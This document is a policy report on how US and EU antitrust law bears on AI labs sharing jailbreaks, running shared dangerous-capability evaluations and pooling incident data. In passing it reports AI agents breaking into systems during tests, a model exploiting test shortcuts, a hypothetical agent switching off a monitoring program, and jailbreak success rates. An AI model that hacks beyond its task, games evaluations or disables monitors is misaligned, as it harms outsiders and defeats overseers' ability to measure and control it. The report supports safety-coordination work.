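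Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains, for AI companies, the two main tests courts use to apply it. In most cases, courts use the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

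A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, meaning that a court won't consider whether there was a good reason for them. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide a market or restrict output. For instance, two labs that agreed not to undercut each other would be illegally fixing prices, even if they did it to pay for safety research.

The Justice Department can bring civil and criminal antitrust cases, and the FTC can bring civil ones. State attorneys general, customers and rival companies can also sue, and a private plaintiff who wins normally receives three times its losses. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that federal officials' decisions about whom to pursue do not bind the states. A lab could have informal federal approval for a safety agreement and still spend years in court.

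The labs also have less official guidance than they once did. From 2000 to 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC had joint guidelines, which stated that competitors sometimes need to collaborate. By June 2026 the two agencies had opened a public inquiry into new ones, and several respondents brought up joint safety work by AI labs.

### Three protections in US law

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act began in 1984 as a law on joint research, and Congress extended it to joint production in 1993. It requires courts to judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. The venture can still lose, but if it has notified the government, a successful plaintiff recovers only actual damages, interest and reasonable legal fees, according to the FTC's summary. For an agreement that cost customers $100 million, the venture would pay $100 million plus interest and fees instead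 of $300 million plus fees.

In 2004 Congress gave the same two protections to standards development organisations. They apply when an organisation writes, revises or interprets a voluntary consensus standard, uses one in conformity assessment, or sets its patent policy, according to the law's text on GovInfo, the US government's publications service.

The law's definition of a standards development organisation, available on GovInfo, excludes the parties taking part in it, including the companies on the committee. Another provision, reproduced by Justia, leaves those parties' antitrust treatment as it was before 2004. Someone harmed by a standard could therefore sue the labs that wrote it for triple damages, and the labs have much more money than the standards body.

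The rules for joint ventures are more useful to the labs themselves, because they protect "any person" making or performing the venture's contract. They cover collecting, exchanging and analyzing research information. But they exclude most agreements that restrict members' other research, so labs couldn't get protection for a pause by calling it a research venture.

A group can notify the government without revealing anything dangerous. A standards body must file documents showing the nature and scope of its work, according to OpenJurist's *15 USC 4305*. The government normally publishes a notice within 30 days. For a joint venture, the notice names the parties and describes the planned activity "in general terms" (GPO, 2011). "Research into attacks on AI safeguards" would probably be enough, without details of the attacks. But the limit on damages applies only to conduct within the scope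 of the notification, and only to claims filed after it takes effect. If a group notified the government about a testing project and then began discussing launch dates, the limit would not cover those discussions.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further. It lets companies exchange "cyber threat indicators" or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law, and they don't have to notify anyone to be protected. The act does not permit price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of customer lists or future competitive plans.

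The weakness of the 2015 act is that it keeps expiring. Congress let it lapse at the end of September 2025, revived it that November, and in early 2026 extended it to 30 September 2026. A lab that wants to rely on it must first check whether Congress has renewed it again.

| Law | Does it protect the labs? | Must the group be open to others? | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint venture rules (1984 and 1993) | Yes | No | Rule of reason; no triple damages after notification |
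| Standards rules (2004) | No, only the organisation | Yes | The same, for the organisation |
| Cybersecurity sharing act (2015) | Yes, while in force | No | Covered exchanges are not antitrust violations |

### Can a closed group qualify?

The 2004 protection seems to exclude the group that would most need secrecy. To qualify, an organisation must have procedures that provide openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. Congress's findings, also on GovInfo, describe notice to everyone known to be affected, a chance to take part, and enough balance to stop any single group from dominating. Six labs that exchange virology questions in private, under a board of only their own representatives, could hardly meet that description.

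The Justice Department made a similar argument about a cybersecurity group in 2019. NSS Labs, which tested security products, had sued several antivirus makers and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), to which they belonged. NSS alleged that they had agreed to boycott testers who didn't follow AMTSO's standard. AMTSO replied that the 2004 law protected it from per se liability. According to Contreras (2019), the department told the court not to dismiss the per se claims, because whether AMTSO qualified as a standards development organisation was a question of fact. The department pointed to the complaint's allegations about AMTSO's membership.

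The department didn't say that AMTSO had failed the test. But a dispute over facts can keep a defendant in a lawsuit through months of expensive document requests. A group of frontier labs would have even more trouble than AMTSO showing that it was open and balanced.

The argument is right about the 2004 law, but a safety exchange loses less than it might seem. The law would have protected only the host, and only while it was developing or applying a standard, which labs aren't doing when they send each other jailbreaks. The joint venture rules suit an exchange better because they protect the members and don't require openness. An agreement outside both sets of rules isn't automatically illegal. It falls under ordinary antitrust law, and courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason anyway.

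The openness test is a much bigger problem for a closed group that wants to write rules for the whole industry. Separating membership from access would help here too. An open standards body would write the rules, and the closed group would keep only the hazardous files.

### The European rules

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors include a chapter on standards. A standardisation agreement normally falls outside the prohibition if it meets four conditions:

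- anyone may take part in setting the standard
- the procedure for adopting it is transparent
- nobody has to comply with it
- everyone can get access to it on FRAND terms

An agreement that fails one of these conditions may still be legal, but the Commission will look at its likely effects. Under the guidelines, a group with limited membership may do less harm if it keeps outsiders informed and consults them. A lab consortium could inform and consult outsiders about a testing method without revealing the test questions.

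Antitrust law has a separate exemption for joint research. It is based on the expectation that cooperation will promote progress when the partners contribute "complementary skills, assets or activities", in the words of the regulation Felstead quotes. But competitors generally qualify only if their combined market share is 25% or less, and the leading labs would probably exceed that in any market a regulator was likely to define.

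EU law is also strict about cooperation on technology. Article 101 specifically mentions agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum, although the carmakers had the technology to exceed it. They were fined even though they had not fixed prices. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel.

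### Three agreements among labs

Suppose the six members of the Frontier Model Forum are considering three agreements: to share new jailbreaks with each other, to evaluate dangerous capabilities with the same method, and to delay the release of any model that scores above a set threshold.

Sharing jailbreaks carries the least antitrust risk of the three. US courts would almost certainly apply the rule of reason, since a warning about a flaw helps each lab improve its product and doesn't stop any of them from competing. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

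The 2015 act may also help, depending on the jailbreak. It covers methods of defeating a "security control", which protects an information system or the information in it. A prompt that makes an AI agent hand over a company's passwords fits that description quite well, but one that makes a chatbot explain how to grow a virus is a poor fit, because the computer is working normally and the danger is to people.

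When labs share jailbreaks with each other, most of the antitrust risk comes from what they might send along with them. A lab that writes "we will fix this before our March launch" in its report reveals a competitive plan. A shared blocklist of suspicious customers could look like a boycott. It would be safer to share the attack pattern and let each lab decide independently whom to block.

A common evaluation method should also fall under the rule of reason if labs can choose whether to use it. The legal risk grows if the labs enforce it against others, for example by refusing to work with any evaluator who uses a different method. NSS accused AMTSO's members of something similar. A method that costs millions of dollars to run could also keep small developers out. Under the Supreme Court's decisions in Hydrolevel and Allied Tube, both standards bodies and the companies that manipulate them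 can be liable.

The labs should word this agreement as a promise to run at least the common tests, so that each can still compete by testing more thoroughly. A promise to run only those tests would begin to look like the carmakers' deal over exhaust.

A joint promise to delay releases is much riskier, because labs that make it are agreeing to restrict output, which is normally illegal per se. Alaga and Schuett proposed a detailed version in 2023. A lab whose model failed a dangerous-capability test would pause work on it and on similar models. Other labs would hear about the failure and pause their own similar models, and work would resume once everyone met set safety thresholds. Felstead analyses four ways to organise this:

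| Version | Who decides on a pause | Antitrust risk, in Felstead's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each lab, under public pressure | Low, because the labs have no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | The labs, through a contract with each other | High; a court may treat it as illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | An outside auditor, through a separate contract with each lab | Easier to defend, but one lab's failed test still restricts its rivals |
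| Legal requirement | The government | None for obeying the law |

A lab that pauses alone runs little antitrust risk but does little for safety, since it mainly gives up its place to a competitor. Felstead observes that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, also prove that an agreement exists.

OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Felstead notes that a company may lawfully decide by itself to stop competing. But the rival would presumably have to accept the assistance, and the charter expects "case-by-case agreements", so the withdrawal would be an agreement between two competitors rather than OpenAI's decision alone.

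The labs might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason to an agreement to delay a release. The Supreme Court has done so for sports leagues, because teams can't sell a season of matches without first agreeing on rules. An independent auditor using objective tests would strengthen the labs' comparison with sports leagues, but the comparison would still be weak because each lab can release a model without its rivals' permission.

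Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that judges cannot weigh competition against public safety because Congress has already decided in favour of competition.

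Bad engineering mostly endangers people who use the building, whereas a catastrophe caused by an AI model could kill people who never bought anything from the lab. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward labs that agree to a pause for that reason, particularly if failed tests triggered the pause and someone monitored it. But no lab can be confident of this before trial, and a European regulator could separately object that the labs had agreed to limit technical development.

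### The fight over an exemption in 2026

In a 2024 submission to a US government agency, Anthropic asked for clearer guidance on safety coordination. Its chief executive went further in September 2026, proposing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "unchecked AI progress". Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei wrote that some of the coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.

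Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work need not wait for one, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The evidence supports Altman on much of that work. The Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement without a waiver, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller also thinks labs have more legal room to cooperate than the argument over a waiver suggests. But Amodei also wanted limits on the pace of progress, and those carry a real legal risk.

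FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that companies requesting both new regulations and an antitrust exemption set off "all of my alarm bells" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He argued that regulation would create barriers to entry and protect the leading companies from challengers, while an exemption would let those companies work together. He gave this as a personal opinion and noted that President Trump would set the policy. The administration later dismissed the request, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The article described the exemption sought as broad.

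Some critics had other reasons to distrust the labs. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the exemption request a ruse.

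Ferguson's objection is strong against a waiver for delaying releases, since the leading lab benefits most when everyone slows down. It is much weaker against a waiver for sharing warnings about jailbreaks, because sharing them wouldn't keep a start-up out of the market, especially if the start-up could receive them too. A narrow waiver could list the permitted subjects and exclude prices, customers and release dates, much as the 2015 act does, but the waiver would not apply in Europe.

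Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. The exemption would protect companies only if the bill became law.

The next day, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (SpaceX's AI division). They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. According to AP, the plaintiffs say this could harm people who pay for the services.

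The subscribers must show that the companies agreed. Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat tacit coordination between a few large companies as a violation of Section 1. Several executives praising the same essay is weak evidence of a secret deal. Competitors may also generally lobby the government together, even for a law that would benefit them. The case would be much stronger if the companies had privately promised each other to hold back a model. Whatever its merits, the lawsuit came within days of Amodei's essay, which helps explain why a lab's lawyers might advise executives to say very little.

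In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which quotes seven answers from antitrust experts on whether labs need special protection to slow down or coordinate the release of new capabilities. In two answers, the experts said existing law was enough, and in four they favoured official guidance without an exemption. The seventh called for "an exemption or guidance" for any explicit coordination.

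The experts disagreed about why an exemption would be a mistake. One thought the labs had shown that they couldn't be trusted to develop AI safely, and wanted the government to regulate them in advance. Another warned of industries that had set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". A third said that letting agencies weigh safety against competition might contradict the *Professional Engineers* decision, and would invite companies to raise many other social goals. A fourth suggested that a standards organisation could deal with safety concerns under current law.

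These answers are useful as arguments, but they make a poor survey because the Chamber chose the experts, wrote the question, and did not say who gave which answer. It asked only about slowing or coordinating releases, so we can learn little from the answers about exchanging jailbreaks or incident reports.

Several of the experts suggested that labs use an existing procedure to ask antitrust agencies about their plans. A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC can issue an advisory opinion. Labs could submit the text of an information-sharing agreement and get an answer about that text, which would help them more than a general statement that safety is important. Such a letter wouldn't stop a private lawsuit, and one of the experts who recommended the procedure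 doubted that today's agencies would handle these requests well.

By November, Amodei had turned to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and limits on the pace of development. Felstead had recommended legislation in June as the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring, but thought it the least likely one in the near term. Such a law would protect only the conduct it required. If it ordered a 60-day wait and the labs privately agreed on 120 days, they would need a defence for the other 60.

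## Hosting shared dangerous-capability evaluations

A common test that labs are free to exceed carries little antitrust risk, but somebody has to write it, keep it secret, run it on each company's models and decide who sees the results. Consortia, labs and government institutes have all done parts of this work. Their progress so far varies greatly across test questions, testing methods, results and access to the models.

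### Keeping the questions secret

MLCommons, an industry consortium that grew out of tests of computer speed, runs AILuminate, a benchmark of how chatbots respond to requests they should refuse. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how a working group open to anyone chose by consensus 12 hazard categories, ranging from defamation to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Three main suppliers wrote the prompts, and MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 at random from the same pool, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard.

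Developers can request the practice set, and anyone can download a tenth of it. The official set, which determines the grades, stays secret. Because both sets come from one pool, a model that does much better on the practice prompts than on the official ones has probably learned the practice prompts without becoming safer. MLCommons also holds reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set.

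The group of language models that judges whether each answer is acceptable is also secret. A developer who knew exactly how these models worked could use them as a filter and get a perfect score with an imperfect model. MLCommons can permanently ban a system from the benchmark if its developer breaks the rules, for instance by advertising a grade after changing the system.

AILuminate is good evidence that an open consortium can keep test questions confidential. The hazard definitions are public, and people from Google, Meta, Nvidia and dozens of other organisations worked on the benchmark. But its questions are much less dangerous than those in a capability test. One of the paper's examples is "How do I make a bomb?", which reveals no dangerous information. The judge only has to recognise that a model has helped, whereas a test of weapons knowledge usually needs a difficult question and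 a stored correct answer.

The benchmark also measures refusal more than capability. A model with no knowledge of anthrax can pass as easily as one with extensive knowledge that refuses to discuss it. In a pilot with images, Ghosh and colleagues found that some open models seemed "safe by accident" because they had misunderstood the request.

AILuminate's main test also does not include skilled attackers, since each prompt is a single message. In a related study, the testing company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its attack prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of improvement. MLCommons later built a separate jailbreak test and keeps its exact attacks private. According to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, no system earned the top grade, "Excellent", and three earned "Very Good". That version was a draft, and MLCommons planned a full one for the first quarter of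 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models scored "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse under attack.

Another weakness of hidden questions is that an evaluator testing a closed model normally sends them to the developer's servers and relies on a promise that the developer won't keep them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a technical alternative that Google tried in August 2026. The model answered the questions inside a sealed computing environment, where the evaluator could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the questions. The pilot used unpublished prompts from MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

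The pilot is encouraging, but Google tested Gemini Flash Lite, one of its lighter models. The sealed environment also ran in Google's own cloud, so evaluators had to trust cryptographic checks on equipment owned by the company they were testing.

Shared hosting could let labs test their models on each other's questions without seeing the questions. The forum post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that labs give their internal tests to outside organisations, which would run them on many models and share only the results. If six labs each contributed one test, every model could be tested on all six. A lab whose model failed would know that the model had a problem but not which question had exposed it, so the problem would be harder to fix.

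Pooling evaluation work would help most where existing tests are sparse. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Pooling would help here because few labs employ, for example, a virologist who can write questions in Swahili.

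### Agreeing on how hard to try

Two careful testers can give the same model very different scores. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) attributes much of the variation to the harness, the software that gives a model tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry failed steps. Scores also depend on how many tokens (small pieces of text) the model is allowed to process. In a cyberattack exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, raising that number from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so the institute had not found the model's limit.

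Scores can also be too high. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a person. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, but this fell to about 6 hours after reviewers removed the cases in which the model had exploited a shortcut in the test.

A standards committee would naturally make everyone use the same harness and budget, which is right for comparing models but can badly underestimate a model that works better with different tools. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the ten-government International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that testers always score answers in the same way, but decide how far to standardise prompts and settings based on what they want to learn.

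Dangerous-capability tests mostly measure what a determined attacker could get from a model, and attackers aren't limited to standardized procedures. A standard could therefore set a minimum effort, with a common budget and set of tools, and require each lab to add the best techniques it has. An auditor could check the minimum fairly easily, but would find it much harder to establish whether a lab had used its best techniques.

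Labs also have a reason to hide those techniques, which can improve their products. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling a model to "think step by step", an instruction that greatly improved performance on many tasks and that developers later built into some products. Bucknall and colleagues consider shared protocols a safer subject for cooperation than shared evaluations, because protocols mostly contain common knowledge. Their argument is about rival countries, but it applies just as well to rival companies.

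OpenAI proposes that standards require evaluators to disclose six things. The last column of the table suggests what each could reveal to a competitor.

| Item | What the evaluator would report | What a rival might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Whether the test compares models, looks for a model's limit or tests its safeguards | Very little |
| Content | The skills or failures that the tasks cover | Which dangers the lab is worried about |
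| Tested system | The model, its settings, tools, harness and safeguards | Features of an unreleased product |
| Budget | Tokens, attempts, time and cost | How expensive the model is to run |
| Elicitation | How testers drew out the result | Techniques that may also improve products |
| Validity checks | How testers looked for shortcuts, refusals, leaked questions and deliberate underperformance | Gaps in the lab's monitoring |

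The list is a sensible basis for a standard, and a committee could adopt it without seeing any dangerous material. But OpenAI makes the disclosures "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", a condition that could let a lab withhold almost anything in the bottom four rows. A standard would have to specify who decides whether a concern is justified.

A committee hosting shared evaluations would also have to avoid favouring one company's tools. OpenAI asks evaluators to test its models at least once through Codex, its own coding agent, and suggests the open-source version as a possible common harness for comparing coding agents. Using Codex to test OpenAI's models is reasonable, since customers use it too. Anthropic would have good reason to object if the committee made Codex the only harness for testing Claude.

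### Deciding who hears the results

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides information about biological tests into three levels:

| Audience | Examples of what they would receive |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general method, model tested, main findings and limitations |
| Trusted networks, including other developers and government agencies | Detailed threat scenarios, methods and analysis, and a general account of elicitation techniques |
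| Only those who need to act on it | Specific weaknesses in a model, private datasets and training data |

Many experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum wanted labs to publish their elicitation techniques, but others disagreed, and there wasn't enough support for the Forum to recommend it. The Forum also lists 18 kinds of information and says that disclosure of eight of them depends on the evaluation's result. Once a model crosses a danger threshold, a lab might publish only an overall risk level and keep most of the potentially harmful details private.

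That rule protects dangerous information, but it means the public learns most about the models that passed. It can also fail to hide a bad result, because if a lab usually publishes 20 pages about its biological tests and then publishes one paragraph, its rivals can guess what happened. Labs could reduce this problem by agreeing on the same public sections for every report, whatever the result. Some of the Forum's experts want more openness when a lab claims that its model lacks a capability. They are right, because outsiders can't judge such a claim without knowing how hard the testers tried.

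The tiers mainly address hazards, but labs also worry about revealing commercial progress. MLCommons avoided that problem in its draft jailbreak test by leaving the systems unnamed. This made the results less embarrassing for developers, but much less useful to anyone who wanted to know which systems were a concern.

A better compromise might be to report only whether a model has crossed an agreed threshold. The other labs would get the warning without learning how far past the threshold their rival's model was. The labs would first have to agree on the threshold, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes an emerging industry consensus on a core threshold for biology.

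### Reusing evidence through Appia

The Appia Foundation wants companies to rely on evidence that others have already produced. According to the Linux Foundation, Appia's specifications will have two layers, called "Requirements and Guidance" and "Assessment Enablement". Going by the names, the first will state what a company must do and the second will help assessors check it. The specifications will come in modules, so each company is assessed only on its own part of a product.

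When a lab shows that its model meets the relevant modules, companies that build on the model can reuse the evidence. A firm making software for banks, for example, would not have to repeat all of the lab's tests. This would save money, and it might give labs a stronger commercial reason to test thoroughly, because customers could demand the evidence.

Evidence about dangerous capabilities does not transfer easily from one system to another, because test results depend on the harness and tools as well as the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that an AI agent and a specialised biology program may together have capabilities that testers would miss by examining each alone. If a customer connects a tested model to a protein-design program, the lab's evidence no longer describes the whole system.

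AILuminate requires a company that adds a new system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model) to present the result as an untested system. Appia's specifications will need a similar rule, perhaps less strict, defining which changes require new tests. Otherwise, companies could use sound evidence about one system to sell a different one.

### Giving outsiders access to the models

In 2025, Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* Both companies temporarily relaxed some external safeguards so that the testers could see more of how the models themselves behaved. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that both found that reasoning models, which work through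 a problem before answering, resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse.

The exercise shows that rival labs will sometimes let each other look for faults in their models. SQ Magazine reported that the companies published the results even though Anthropic had by then restricted OpenAI's access to Claude over violations of its terms of service. But the models were already public, so neither company had to reveal what it would release next, and the tests concentrated on behaviour such as misuse and false answers. The exercise is therefore weaker evidence that a lab would let a competitor measure the dangerous capabilities of an unreleased model.

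Direct exchanges also become unwieldy as the group grows. If every lab tests every other lab's models, two labs need two sets of tests and six labs need 30. A single outside evaluator could cover all six labs with six sets, and no lab would have to give a competitor special access.

Government institutes already do some of this work. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had given the US and UK institutes early versions of its o3 model. The US institute tested o3's cyber and biological capabilities, and the UK institute's tests included cyber and chemical risks. The two institutes had jointly tested o1, an earlier OpenAI model, in 2024.

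The wider government network has also run a pilot exercise. Bucknall and colleagues report that it used Inspect, testing software from the UK institute, and Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the network's members met in San Diego in 2025 to work towards consensus on evaluation.

The network's July 2026 guidance is useful but covers only existing automated tests. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous. Labs most need a common method for these tests, and the guidance refers readers elsewhere for several of them.

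Testing can itself cause harm. In August 2026, the UK institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The institute was one of two testing organisations that described models trying, sometimes successfully, to break into other people's systems. A common standard for isolating models during tests would be a good early project for almost any host, because it would protect outsiders and labs could follow it without revealing their test questions or scores.

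Access still depends on the lab's consent. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside testing as a complement to the labs' own assessments of capabilities and safeguards, for use "where appropriate". If the lab decides what is appropriate, it can let testers assess the models it is confident about and deny them access to the others.

### What standards committees can settle

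For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people who write AI standards, use them or work for competing organisations. The interviewees generally respected the big international bodies for their reputation, procedures and broad membership. But they also said that companies had weak incentives to adopt the standards, some groups struggled to take part, committees were poorly equipped to settle questions of value, and the technology was changing too fast.

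Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal standards bodies should concentrate on "trailing-edge" problems, which experts already understand fairly well, such as management procedures and general rules for testing. Industry consortia and government institutes would write the detailed specifications for new kinds of tests.

The study acknowledges one important limitation. Its detailed case was fairness in language models, and fairness is unusually difficult to standardise. One interviewee said that a standard based on an American rule of thumb for detecting discrimination would be illegal to use in Britain. Countries are less likely to disagree about whether a model gave correct instructions for growing a virus.

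They may still disagree about how much extra help to a would-be attacker is too much, which is partly a value judgement. The findings about speed also apply well here, because the tests change faster than ISO can finish a project. Roberts and Ziosi's division of labour is therefore persuasive for dangerous capabilities, even though the interviews were mainly about another subject.

The division requires the organisations to work together, which they have so far done unevenly. MLCommons has a formal liaison with ISO and IEC's AI committees, but Roberts and Ziosi found that links with the government institutes appeared weak. The interviewees described OpenAI as largely absent from formal standards work, although the company now says it takes part in SC 42.

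### One biological test under four hosts

Suppose several labs want to know whether their models help people without advanced training carry out a hazardous laboratory procedure. They choose an uplift study, which compares people who have a model with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. To avoid creating a real danger, the study uses a harmless procedure that requires similar skills.

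One lab recruits 100 people and gives half of them access to its model. Of the 50 people with access, 24 succeed, compared with 12 of the 50 without it. The estimated uplift is 24 percentage points, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 42 points, so the model might be slightly helpful or extremely helpful.

Labs could improve the estimate by sharing their results for the people without a model, since that group does the same thing in every lab's study. If four labs each contributed 50 such people, and 24% of the combined 200 succeeded, the first lab's interval would narrow to about 9 to 39 points. This works only if all four labs use the same tasks and recruit people with similar backgrounds, both of which a common standard could specify.

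The table compares how the study would work in an ISO committee, an ordinary open Linux Foundation project, a closed group like the Frontier Model Forum, and a government institute.

| Step | ISO committee | Linux Foundation project | Closed forum | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define uplift and the general method | Possible, but slow | Possible and faster | Possible | Possible |
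| 2. Write the tasks and scoring guide | **Fails:** too many people would see them | **Fails:** the work is public | Possible | Possible, with security-cleared experts |
| 3. Recruit participants | Outside its job | Outside its usual job | Labs share a protocol and comparison group | Possible |
| 4. Get the model without its usual safeguards | No access | No access | Each lab uses its own model | **May fail:** the lab can refuse |
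| 5. Run and score the study | Could standardise the calculation | Could supply the software | **Fails on independence:** each lab marks its own work | Possible |
| 6. Decide whether the result is dangerous | Could define how to justify a threshold | Could publish criteria | Possible, but every judge has a model at stake | Possible |
| 7. Report the result | Could standardise the format | Could publish the format | Private sharing works; publication depends on the labs | Government and the lab learn the result; rivals may not |

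The ISO committee and the Linux Foundation project both fail at the second step. Changing the licence would not solve the open project's problem, because strangers would already be able to read the tasks. The Forum's guidelines would restrict the detailed methods of uplift studies to trusted networks or an even smaller audience. Both bodies could still do useful work on the first and last steps, and an open project could write the program that assigns participants to groups and calculates the uplift.

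The closed forum works much better because its members can agree on the tasks, protect them by contract and combine their comparison groups. Its weakness is that a lab can decide that several participants who nearly succeeded should count as failures. If the lab reclassified six of the 24 successes, the estimated uplift would fall by half, from 24 points to 12. The lab might have a good scientific reason, but it would also have a commercial interest in the lower estimate. An outside scorer who didn't know which participants had used the model would largely solve this problem, if the members agreed to hire one.

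A government institute can do nearly all of the evaluation work itself, and it has no competing model. But under a voluntary arrangement it may never receive the model, or may receive it too late to finish a study that needs 100 volunteers. It also can't do much to keep other labs informed unless its agreements allow it to share results. If it finds a large uplift in one company's model and is allowed to tell only that company, the other labs will go on testing, and perhaps releasing, similar models without the warning.

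## Hosting incident data

When an AI agent breaks into somebody's computer system, the lab's engineers have to stop it, and the authorities need to know how serious it is. Other labs need to know whether their own agents might do the same. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief recommends separate channels for these three purposes.

### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes incident response from ongoing information sharing and from formal incident reporting to an authority. Incident response means containing the event and repairing the damage. The affected company leads it, under time pressure and often without knowing all the facts.

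Legal reporting duties can discourage labs from sharing incident data with each other. California gives labs 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. Suppose Lab A tells the other labs that one of its agents switched off a monitoring program during training, and Lab B searches its own records and finds two similar cases. Lab B may now have discovered something reportable, and its lawyers may wish it had not searched. If an engineer at another lab replies to Lab A that this sounds like a loss of control, the reply could later help prove when Lab A knew it had a reportable incident.

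No design can completely separate sharing incident data with other labs from reporting it to regulators, because a lab can't forget what it has learned. But a legislature could bar regulators from using messages from an approved exchange as evidence, while still requiring labs to report any serious incident they find.

Reporting can also interfere with incident response. Engineers who expect a regulator to read their notes may write less frankly, and a lab that must explain an event within two days may send a poor guess. The Forum wants deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis, which is reasonable for a final report but also gives a lab an excuse to say nothing for weeks. A better rule would require the lab to send a short notice within days, describing what happened and who may be affected, and an explanation once it has one.

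The Frontier Model Forum offers only the sharing channel. In slides for a NIST workshop two days after the brief, it said that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

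The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA arranged for NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. It works like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA an account of what went wrong. The form has a separate strip for the reporter's name and contact details.
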